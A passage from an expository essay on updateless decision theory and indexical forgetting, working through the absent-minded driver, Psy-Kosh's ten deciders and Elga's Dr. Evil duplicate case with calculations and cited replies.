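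They prefer the optimal version, and the payoffs support that preference here. If Alice now thinks that half of all predictors should have counted as crazy, she loses 5 on average by refusing to swerve, but only 1 by letting normal predictors exploit her.

### Can a threat put itself into the prior?

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo asked what the proposal achieves if agents can influence how each other's awareness grows. A bully could threaten an open-minded agent to make her aware of a kind of threatener she hadn't considered, and she would then give in. Agents would race to commit to strange strategies so that others would have to account for those strategies in their priors. The reply was that an open-minded agent only gives others a reason to show her things she would have wanted to know from the start. If Alice had known about crazy predictors all along, she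 would have swerved anyway, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent.

This is a good answer if the probability she gives to crazy predictors doesn't depend on how she came to think of them. Suppose she would have given them 5 per cent after reading about them in a book, but gives them 50 per cent because one seems to be driving at her. She has then let the observation back into K, and bullies can exploit this. Kokotajlo found it plausible that a reconstructed prior is harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, since behaviour the prior already allows for doesn't change it, but he doubted that this would solve the whole problem.

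Much therefore depends on how Alice sets the new prior, which Macé and colleagues treat as an input to their model. They discuss a popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism, under which, if she used to think rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after realizing there might be hail. The proposal doesn't settle what probability to give hail, and its critics argue that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. One commenter advised reserving some probability from the start for things one hasn't thought of. According to the reply, this could prevent some bad commitments, but Alice must still decide what to do once she has thought of the crazy predictor.

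Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes a more definite rule, which treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. Each is guaranteed at least what it would expect if the agent simply updated. The agent then chooses the policy π with the largest product of gains,

Π (E[U | *h*, π] − E[U | *h*, π₀]),

where *h* runs over the hypotheses and π₀ is what an updating agent would do. This is Nash's rule again, applied inside a single mind. It prevents the agent from sacrificing one hypothesis entirely for the sake of another.

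In the threat case, the result depends on what the hypotheses are about. An updating agent yields and loses 10. If one hypothesis is that *this* threatener is stubborn and the other is that he is a predictor, resisting is 90 worse than yielding under the first. Resisting is therefore not an improvement under both hypotheses, and the agent yields. If the hypotheses are instead that 2 per cent or 5 per cent of threateners are stubborn, resisting gains 8 under one and 5 under the other, so the agent resists. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability so that the result depends less on how the prior is divided, but no weight turns a loss of 90 into a gain. His earlier *In defense of open minded UDT* describes a similar obstacle in counterfactual mugging, where the agent pays if the coin lands on one side and gets nothing in return on that side.

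### When both sides have thought of everything

If Ann insisted on $66.67 only because she had never heard of Nash's rule, open-mindedness can prevent a conflict with Ben. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts this but argues that the harder problem remains. Two updateless agents who each ignore the other's demand, so as not to lose bargaining power, are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to dare if it expects the other to swerve, and they may not start from the same prior.

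Ann and Ben can get into this position after learning both rules. Suppose that Ann can insist on $66.67 or settle for $50, that Ben can hold out for $50 or settle for $33.33, and that a fight leaves both with nothing. Ann should insist if she thinks that fewer than a quarter of people like Ben will hold out, and Ben should hold out if he thinks that fewer than a third of people like Ann will insist. If she expects 20 per cent of people like Ben to hold out and he expects 30 per cent of people like Ann to insist, each follows the best policy on their own prior, and they fight.

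They could avoid this if everyone committed to the same fair demand, but according to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, there is no strong reason to expect that. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on ways for agents to limit the damage without agreeing on what is fair. For example, Ann and Ben might keep their original demands but agree in advance to fight by less destructive means if those demands clash. One difficulty is that an agent who expects a less destructive fight may demand more, and an opponent who expects this may refuse the agreement.

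Macé and colleagues set aside logical updatelessness, including the question of which probabilities to give mathematical claims before working them out. Kokotajlo thought the problem would come back there, because agents who ignore everything they observe can still influence one another through what they work out. If Alice can read the predictor's program, she may be able to calculate that he will dare before he moves. She then has no observation to forget, and open-mindedness doesn't determine whether she should forget the calculation.

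## The absent-minded driver and the ten deciders: forgetting your place among selves with one aim

In the coin toss and the threat, somebody acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. An agent's plan and his choice in the moment can also differ without a predictor, if he has to make the same choice more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein gave the best-known example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

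A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. So he can't plan to do one thing at the first exit and another at the second.

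If he must either always exit or always continue, he should continue and settle for the motel. He does better if he can leave the matter to chance. Let *p* be his probability of continuing at any intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the trip is worth

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the trip is then worth 4/3.

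### A change of mind on the road

Now he reaches an intersection. He was certain to reach one, so he has learned nothing about the road, but he can ask which one this is. On his plan he always reaches the first and reaches the second two times in three. So 3 out of every 5 arrivals are at the first, and his credence that he is there now is 0.6.

If he is at the first, continuing with probability *p* from here on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff seems to be

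0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1/3. By this calculation, switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and keeping to 2/3 is worth only 1.6. He wants to exit twice as often as he planned, although his tastes are the same and nobody has told him anything.

He would be wrong to switch. If he reasons like this at every intersection, he also does so at the first, so he would continue one time in three throughout and his trip would be worth V(1/3) = 1, the same as always continuing. The credence of 0.6 was correct only for someone who had been continuing two times in three. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a driver who reasons this way will stick to only one strategy during the trip, exiting with probability 5/9. That strategy is worth about 1.19, less than the one he planned in the bar.

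When the driver is in the bar, K contains facts about the road, the payoffs and his bad memory. On the road he adds "I am at an intersection now". This changes his probabilities, even though he already knew he would reach an intersection. Indexical forgetting here means leaving that statement out of K when he weighs policies.

### Holding the other intersection fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox, because the driver at the intersection is mistaken about his options. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report the argument in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, he can decide only what to do at the intersection where he is. He cannot control what he does at the other one, though he knows that he will reason the same way there.

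Let *q* be the probability with which he continues at the other intersection. His credence in being at the first is then 1/(1 + *q*). Exiting pays 4 if he is at the second and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth

4*q*/(1 + *q*).

Continuing pays 1 if he is at the second. If he is at the first, it takes him to the second, where he can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q*. Altogether it is worth

(4 − 2*q*)/(1 + *q*).

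The two are equal only when *q* is 2/3, and both are then worth 1.6. If he expected to continue less often than that elsewhere, he would want to continue here, and if he expected to continue more often, he would want to exit. At 2/3 he has no reason to change the plan.

The plan survives only weakly, though. Schwarz (2008) objects in *The Absentminded Driver* that a driver who is sure that *q* is 2/3 is indifferent between all his options. He then has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 in particular, so it is unclear how he can be sure that he does so at the other intersection. The method also gives no stable answer if he cannot randomize. A driver who expects to continue elsewhere finds that exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1, so he exits. One who expects to exit elsewhere concludes that he must be at the first intersection, so he continues. Planning in advance gives an answer even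 in this case. Piccione and Rubinstein also question the psychology, asking why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thought the whole apparatus unnecessary. In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), he asked why the driver doesn't just remember the plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out. Doing so doesn't require the probability of being at the first intersection. Dai suspected that the economists had passed over this approach partly because that probability seems as though it ought to matter. Piccione and Rubinstein do say that keeping to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they couldn't settle how someone who maximizes expected payoff at each moment could follow it.

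### A sign at the exit

Now suppose the driver can read a sign at each intersection. His policy can assign different actions to different signs, so he continues at "first" and exits at "second". He gets home every time, and the trip is worth 4 instead of 4/3.

As with the umbrella, an updateless driver leaves what he sees out of K and uses it only to carry out his policy. The sign needn't be perfect. If each one is right 9 times in 10, independently of the other, the same policy is worth

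0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) = 3.33,

and he can calculate this without asking how likely he is to be at the first intersection given what the sign says. A driver who took indexical forgetting to mean ignoring the sign altogether would be left with 4/3. That would be foolishness.

Knowing his place therefore helps the driver when his policy can depend on it. It caused trouble earlier only when he had partial knowledge of his place and used it to evaluate a policy that would also govern his behaviour at the other intersection. A driver who is certain he is at the second intersection exits, and one who is certain he is at the first continues, expecting to exit at the next.

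### Ten people and a coin

Several people who share an aim but can't talk to one another are in much the same position as one person who forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from a 1957 work by Isbell, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose agents have the same interests. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, likewise gives both team games and the absent-minded driver as examples of decisions under forgetting.

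A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh posed a problem of this sort. Ten people want as much money as possible to go to a charity. They sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider". On tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person only her own role, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". If the deciders all say yea, he gives the charity $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they all say nay, he gives $700 either way. If they disagree, he gives nothing.

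Before anyone learns her role, a policy of saying yea is worth ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100, or $550. A policy of saying nay is worth $700, so the ten should plan to say nay.

Then one of them, Carol, learns that she is a decider. She had 9 chances in 10 of this on tails and 1 in 10 on heads, so she is now 90 per cent confident of tails. She assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, and yea seems to be worth

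0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

She says yea. So does everybody else who reasons like her, and over many rounds the charity receives an average of $550.

Carol's 90 per cent is correct as a probability. In 20 rounds with ten heads and ten tails, there are 10 deciders on heads and 90 on tails. If all 100 guess tails, 90 are right. Carol should use that figure if she is betting her own money on the coin.

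By the standard of the plan, her mistake loses money in the rounds when she isn't a decider. She is a decider half the time, and the yea policy then brings in $910 on average. In the other half, the coin probably landed heads, and the same policy brings in an average of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100, or $190. Averaging the two halves gives the planner's $550. She can't safely treat the two observations separately, because what happens after she hears "you are not a decider" depends entirely on what the policy has the deciders do.

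Carol could answer that she *is* a decider, so the rounds in which she isn't are as unreal to her as heads is to the person Omega asks for $100. Some writers on LessWrong classify the problem as a kind of counterfactual mugging. If she plays once and cares only about how things are likely to be, given everything she knows, nay costs the charity $210 on average, and she has no more reason to follow the plan than the person Omega asks has to pay. The driver can't answer this way, because every possible trip passes at least one intersection. Reaching one rules out no trips, so he has none to disregard. The case for forgetting one's place is therefore stronger for him than for Carol.

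Her group would also benefit from more knowledge if it could use that knowledge as an input. If the deciders could find out how many of them there were, they could say yea when there were nine and nay when there was one. That policy is worth ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $700, or $850.

### Counting the same thing twice

A popular diagnosis is that Carol counts the extra deciders twice. Tails has nine deciders and heads has one. She uses this first when she updates, which makes tails nine times as likely as heads. She uses it again when she credits her own "yea" with the full $1,000 because the other eight will say it too, so on tails nine people each take full credit for one donation.

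She can put this right by dropping either count. If she doesn't update, she compares $550 with $700. If she updates but takes credit for only a ninth of what nine people bring about, she gets

yea: 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

nay: 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

Both figures are a fifth of the planner's, so she says nay. Another repair is for her to imagine that the organiser picks one decider at random and acts on that person's answer, which makes no difference if the deciders all agree. The chance that Carol is a decider and he picks her is 1/10 on heads and 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 on tails. Because these chances are equal, being the person whose answer counts gives her no evidence about the coin, and her probability of tails returns to one half.

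Some people have defended doing both. They say that the number of others who act along with you is a real effect of your choice, and that you would be wrong to ignore it. The defence looks most plausible when the money arrives once per decider, so suppose that it does. Each decider now controls her own donation. Saying "yea" sends $1,000 on tails or $100 on heads, and saying "nay" sends $950 either way.

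| How Carol counts | Yea | Nay |
|---|---|---|
| No update, every donation | $4,550 | $4,750 |
| Update, her own donation only | $910 | $950 |
| Update, every donation | $8,110 | $7,790 |

Yea comes out ahead only in the last row, and a group that follows that row costs the charity $200 a round. The other donations are real, but Carol already accounted for them when she updated.

The driver's figure of 1.6 comes from the same kind of counting. In nine typical trips on his plan, three end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 a trip. But the six longer trips pass two intersections each. If he averages over the 15 arrivals, the trips home and to the motel each count twice, the disasters count once, and he gets 24/15, or 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein report an observation by Grove and Halpern that the driver, while in the bar, would think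 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse it as soon as he reached an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change without any new information.

The driver can harmlessly value the trip at 1.6 if he is only describing an average over arrivals, but not if he then chooses *p* to maximize that average. With his credence adjusted to fit each *p*, the average is (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which peaks near *p* = 0.53. At that *p*, the average is about 1.67, but the trip's expected payoff is only about 1.28. The error, as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, is that the formula counts a journey through both intersections twice, although it pays off only once.

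### Beliefs that agree with the plan

If the fault lies in counting twice, perhaps the driver can keep his beliefs about where he is and count only once. The two main rules for forming such beliefs take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, remembers no earlier waking, and must say how likely heads is. Thirders answer 1/3, because they give each waking equal weight. Halfers answer 1/2, because they keep the coin's original probability and split the 1/2 for tails between its two wakings. If the driver follows his plan, the probability that he is at the first intersection is 0.6 by the thirder rule and 2/3 by the halfer rule.

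He also has to decide whether to hold his other choice fixed or let it move with this one. The combinations lead him to these probabilities of continuing:

| | Hold the other choice fixed | Let the other choice move with this one |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| Halfing | 0.74 | 2/3 |

Two combinations of credence and decision rule lead to the same choice as the plan. Aumann and colleagues defend thirding while holding the choice at the other intersection fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. Schwarz defends halfing and treats the two choices as linked, which suits an evidential decision theorist. His combination has the further advantage of giving an expected payoff of exactly 4*p* − 3*p*² for every value of *p*, so a driver who has only a few biased coins to choose from can rank them correctly. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity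 of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study refined versions of both approaches as alternatives to optimizing in advance.

Halfing can lose money in other cases. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a road that has one intersection or two, with equal probability. A traveller never exits, and at each intersection someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the road has one intersection and costs her $1 if it has two. A halfer thinks the odds are even and accepts. But on the longer road she loses the bet twice, so she loses 45 cents a trip on average. She can avoid this by counting both of her linked bets, as the bottom right of the table requires. That doesn't protect her completely, because Vincent Conitzer has constructed bets, spread over time, on which evidential halfers are sure to lose.

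Thirding works for a reason that a little calculus makes clear. The slope of the plan's value is V′(*p*) = 4 − 6*p*. Subtract the value of exiting from the value of continuing, as Aumann and colleagues' driver sees them, and the result is

(4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*).

This is the same slope, divided by the average number of intersections he passes. If he changes *p* very slightly at every intersection, the total effect is the sum of the effects at each one, weighted by how often he gets there. Thirding weights the intersections in the same proportions. At the best *p* the slope is zero, so he sees no gain from changing his mind.

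Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the approach to games with several players and showed that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate a sharper result from earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, that a policy passes exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its value as judged in advance.

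Bad policies can meet that condition too. If the driver gets 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the trip is worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*². He should always continue, for a payoff of 2. Always exiting is worth only 1 but also passes, because he is sure that he is at the first intersection, and if he drove on he would exit at the second and get nothing. Continuing one time in four passes as well, though it is worth 0.875, less than any other policy. Similarly, if Carol, one of the ten deciders, takes it as fixed that the others say yea, then a nay from her on tails means disagreement and no donation. Nay is then worth only $70 to her, against $910 for yea, so the $550 policy passes alongside the $700 one. To find the best policy that passes, an agent has to compare them as plans, which the test was supposed to let her avoid.

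### Thinking you may be the prediction

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same approach can cover agents who face predictors instead of copies. Their starting point is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he foresaw that she would take it alone. A causal decision theorist normally takes both, since the money is already there or not. But suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make his forecast. Taking one box is then better by

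0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She has reached the updateless answer by being unsure who she is, without leaving anything out of K.

A harder case has twin sisters in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, with her memory wiped in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both sisters cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only she herself does. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

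1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and copied the majority five times in six. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives a credence of 6/7 to being a simulation. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 then passes the test and is the best plan. Never cooperating also passes, as does cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is her worst policy.

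The method matches the plan only if Dorothea can randomize and, once the policies are fixed, choices made at different times are independent of one another. A model with a definite number of simulations works only if the other party's behaviour is a suitable polynomial in the agent's own probabilities. Cooper and colleagues' most general rule requires only that the behaviour depend smoothly on those probabilities, with a well-defined slope. If the behaviour jumps, as it might with a predictor who rewards only people above some threshold, then in some cases no reasonable rule for self-locating belief works. The method also adds up effects at different places on a single scale of value, so it doesn't work for someone whose duplicate wants something else.

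## Dr. Evil and his duplicate: forgetting which copy you are

Two copies can want different outcomes even if they describe their aims in the same words, as when each thinks "spare me the pain". The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes two such copies. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both men are reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

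Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to Dup. But if he can't tell which of the two he is, he has a selfish reason to surrender. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

### Why exactly half?

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but he can't use this memory to rule out being Dup, because he knows that Dup seems to remember the same thing. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car for the night. O'Leary will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. He will remember no earlier waking either time, so he can't tell from memory whether it is 1:00 or 2:00.

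This shows that Dr. Evil should be unsure, but not how unsure he should be. To address that, Elga adds a coin toss. While a man called Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent, and learning that he is Al shouldn't change this, because the toss didn't affect whether he was duplicated. Elga's controversial claim is that the probability should also stay at 10 per cent if Al learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

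These claims imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities therefore get 45 per cent each and "heads and Al" gets 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". The two possibilities in which he is Al add up to 50 per cent, so Al should be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

To defend the controversial claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up. If a coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Al knew beforehand that somebody would wake with these experiences whichever way the coin landed, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking. If he trusted his memories, he would conclude that it had landed heads, but the duplicate would wrongly conclude the same after tails.

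A sceptic can resist at this point. Suppose Al thinks that the chance he is the original is *a*, whatever the coin did. On waking in the coma experiment, his probability for heads should be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)),

which equals 10 per cent only if *a* is one half. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of being the original will wake up 50 per cent sure of heads, and will regard that as the correct response to having woken. The coma story therefore makes equal credence attractive, but it won't move anyone who already rejects it.

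Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects it because he thinks Al has no basis for any precise number. He compares Al to Jane, who knows nothing about horses in a race except that her neighbour Mack picks one by rolling a fair die. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She can no longer be confident that the chance of a 2 is one in six, because she has linked the die to a race she knows nothing about. In the same way, Al links the coin to the question of who he is. Weatherson would let Al give both possibilities the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. He adds that equal credence fails if there are infinitely many duplicates, since each would get a probability of zero and the probabilities could not add up to one.

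Dr. Evil has only one duplicate, and he may not need a precise number. Suppose that the original would lose 10 by surrendering, because he would lose his battlestation, and that the duplicate would lose 100 by resisting. If *w* is Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup, he expects to lose 10(1 − *w*) by surrendering and 100*w* by resisting. He should surrender whenever *w* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and every number between 0.2 and 0.8 is above that. Weatherson's objection would matter to Dr. Evil only if the range included numbers below 1/11, and Weatherson allows that it might.

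### Staying sure of who you are

A more serious challenge is that Dr. Evil should never have started to doubt who he was. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, asks you to imagine that on Monday you start building a copy of your own brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. On Monday you were confident that you were an ordinary person, and since then you have learned nothing that you would have considered a reason to doubt it. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that your evidence on Friday no longer favours being the ordinary person over being the copy, and concludes that rational people don't always fit their beliefs to their evidence.

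He argues that doubters can foresee their own losses. Suppose you copy your whole body, and on Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if you ever went to school. By Saturday you are no longer sure that you did, because you might be the new copy, who didn't, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents and lose 30 cents. Doubters can also give themselves good news. Someone who finds a lump in his neck could have 100 copies of himself made, all with harmless lumps, and then feel confident that his own lump is harmless.

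Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could use a similar trick. He could fill his battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences, and arrange for them to be tortured if they ever surrender. With the payoffs above, one such brain is enough to make resisting the better choice. Dr. Evil would then think it equally likely that he was himself, Dup or the brain, and would expect to lose about 36.7 (110/3) by surrendering and about 33.3 (100/3) by resisting. The PDF could win again by making a second Dup, and so on. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the Earth's fate might depend on a "brain race". If Schwarz is right, there is no race, because Dr. Evil knows who he is throughout.

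Schwarz also argues that becoming unsure predictably makes your beliefs less accurate. This is true of the original, but doubt makes the duplicate's beliefs more accurate. Suppose we measure a person's error by the square of the distance between his credence and the truth. If both men are certain that they are the original, one has an error of 0 and the other an error of 1, for an average of 1/2. If both are 50 per cent sure, each has an error of 1/4. Schwarz can fairly reply that he is asking how one person should change his mind over time, and the duplicate didn't exist on Monday. But then the argument from accuracy works only if we leave out the duplicate's errors.

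If Elga is right, Dr. Evil has nothing to forget. After the message, he no longer knows who he is, and an ordinary selfish agent in his position would surrender. If Schwarz is right, the original still knows that he is the original, so indexical forgetting means leaving something he knows out of K.

### Three things he might take for granted

If K contains the fact that he is the original, he loses 10 by surrendering and nothing by resisting, so he resists. If K contains everything except which copy he is, he expects to lose 5 by surrendering and 50 by resisting, so he surrenders.

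Now suppose he also forgets that the PDF has made a duplicate. K still includes the PDF's habits, and we can assume that the PDF predicts people perfectly and duplicates only those who would surrender. If his policy is to surrender, the PDF will make Dup and send the message, and he again expects to lose 5. If his policy is to resist, the PDF won't make Dup or send the message, and he will lose nothing, so he resists.

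| What K leaves out | Expected loss from surrendering | Expected loss from resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10 | 0 | Resist |
| Which copy he is | 5 | 50 | Surrender |
| Which copy he is, and that Dup exists | 5 | 0 | Resist |

The two kinds of forgetting therefore have opposite effects. The PDF can coerce Dr. Evil if he forgets only which copy he is, but not if he also forgets the duplication. However, he can't be sure that the PDF would duplicate him only if he would give in. If there is a chance *s* that it would duplicate him whatever his policy was, resisting loses him 50*s* on average, and he should resist only if *s* is below 0.1, the same threshold as for an ordinary threat.

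In Elga's story, the PDF apologises for not addressing its reader by name, because doing so would defeat its purpose. If the message had named its reader, Dr. Evil could have adopted the policy "resist if the message is for Dr. Evil, surrender if it is for Dup", and neither copy would have lost anything. The name would help him as a road sign would help the absent-minded driver.

### Forgetting whose side you are on

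Someone who forgets the result of Omega's coin toss becomes unsure what the world is like, but Dr. Evil can know everything about his world, including where both men are and what each could lose, and still not know which man he is. If he then learns from the PDF that he is on the moon, his expected loss from resisting falls from 50 to 0, because he now knows which of the two losses is his own. Dup is in just as much danger as before. This problem didn't arise for the absent-minded driver or the ten deciders, because everyone involved wanted the same trip home or the same donation.

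The expected losses of 5 for surrendering and 50 for resisting are half of the two men's combined losses, which are 10 and 100. A selfish man who has no idea which copy he is will therefore make the same choice as a man who cares about both copies equally. *another attempt to explain udt*, a LessWrong post, sums up the updateless view as "You're all your copies at once". This holds until you learn which copy you are, and while it holds you can't favour one copy over another.

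Wei Dai asked in *Where do selfish values come from?* how anyone could build a selfish agent. He described three designs:

- an agent that values only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure
- an agent whose creator gives it a fixed goal containing a detailed description of one individual, namely itself
- an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anybody who hasn't observed the same thing

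The pleasure seeker and the agent whose concern keeps shrinking both refuse to pay Omega and would have reason to redesign themselves. The agent with the fixed description is stable, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

The discussion under Dai's post has a simpler example of the instability. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either, she expects 0.5 units from a selfish chooser and 1 unit from a generous one, so she hopes the chooser will be generous. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will take the 1 unit, so she has a reason to stop being an egoist before she is copied.

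This argument relies on her seeing both copies as her own future. Elga also has Dr. Evil say, before the message arrives, that he doesn't care about any duplicates the PDF may be foolish enough to create. This Dr. Evil expects to remain the man on the moon, and he would gladly bind himself to resist. So asking what an egoist would have precommitted to before the copying doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on whom he expected to become.

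Dai saw two ways for a selfish agent to become stable. It could permanently keep its present concern for one individual, or decide that its concern should never have narrowed and return to its earlier values. If it returns to the values it had before its first observation, it is no longer selfish at all. He didn't know which a person should do, or whether doing neither might be better.

Updateless decision theory avoids the choice because its utility function assigns a value to each complete history of the world. Such a history contains a man on the moon and a man in a laboratory, but neither is labelled "me". As Dai has pointed out, the agent needn't value its copies equally. It may weight the original's losses by *a* and the duplicate's by *b*, as long as its observations never change these weights. Surrendering then means a weighted loss of 10*a* and resisting means one of 100*b*, so the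 agent surrenders if *b* is more than a tenth of *a*. If *b* is zero, it resists in both rooms, including the one where the PDF is about to torture it.

Dr. Evil wanted to avoid harm to himself, whichever of the two he turned out to be, and no choice of weights captures that preference. Dai lists this among the theory's open problems, since people seem to have values of this kind.

### Selfishness without probabilities

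Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) tries to settle such cases using only the ordinary probabilities of events, what the copies want, and the fact that identical copies will choose alike, without asking how likely you are to be one copy or another. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two identical people on tails. It offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should each person be willing to pay for the coupon?

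Let the price be £*x*. If the copies are devoted to a common cause, the cause gains 2(1 − *x*) on tails and loses *x* on heads. This averages 1 − 1.5*x*, so they should buy at any price below about 67p. If they want to maximize the average welfare of whoever exists, that average rises by only 1 − *x* on tails and still falls by *x* on heads, so they should buy only below 50p.

For selfish copies, Armstrong needs to know what counts as oneself. Call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. Beauty might care only about her own body, so that she loses nothing in a world where only Snow White exists and buys a worthless coupon. Her expected gain is then

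¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

and she pays up to 67p. Alternatively, she might regard whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has the same mind. The zero then becomes −*x*, and she pays only up to 50p. Armstrong calls these physical and psychological selfishness. In his view, selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who are able to change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

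Armstrong's argument is strongest when the copies share a goal, because someone who existed before the copying would want to commit them all to the best plan. Selfish copies don't share a goal, so he needs a further principle that agents should make the same choice in any two situations where their linked decisions give each of them the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object, and suggests treating the principle as a deal that selfish agents would want everybody to keep. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a reply to a version in which Armstrong gave selfish agents a single price of one half, questions whether this can work. A benevolent creator could choose a policy for copies who share a goal, but couldn't share the goals of people who each want the gain for themselves.

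Dr. Evil would have little reason to accept such a deal. He would give up 10 to save Dup from losing 100, and Dup has nothing to offer in return. Beauty and Snow White at least had an equal chance of being the only person created, but chance didn't decide who would be on the moon. The deal would appeal to Dr. Evil only if he didn't know who he was, and Elga and Schwarz disagree about whether he knows.

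Scott Garrabrant would treat that disagreement as one about values. He thinks of probabilities as weights on how much you care about different possible universes. If he believes a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, he cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. He would treat all indexical uncertainty as a matter of values in this way, but keep ordinary probabilities for uncertainty about logic.

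Dr. Evil's case fits this view. He surrenders out of doubt if *w*/(1 − *w*) is above 1/10, and out of concern for Dup if *b*/*a* is above 1/10. Someone who sees only his choice can't tell which motive he has. But the motives can lead to different choices if he can find out which copy he is. A Dr. Evil who is merely unsure would pay to find out, and would resist if he learned that he was on the moon. One who cares equally about both copies would surrender even after learning this, provided that Dup would still make the same choice.

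Garrabrant's view also makes it hard to say that anyone is mistaken about which copy he is. He allows that a belief can be wrong if you derived it badly from more basic ones, but the most basic weights can't be wrong. If Dup's most basic weights put everything on the man on the moon, he makes no error by resisting, even as the torturers come in. Most people in Dup's position would care a great deal about the man in the laboratory, and Dai has asked where preferences like Dup's are supposed to come from.

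### Foolish, or only unselfish?

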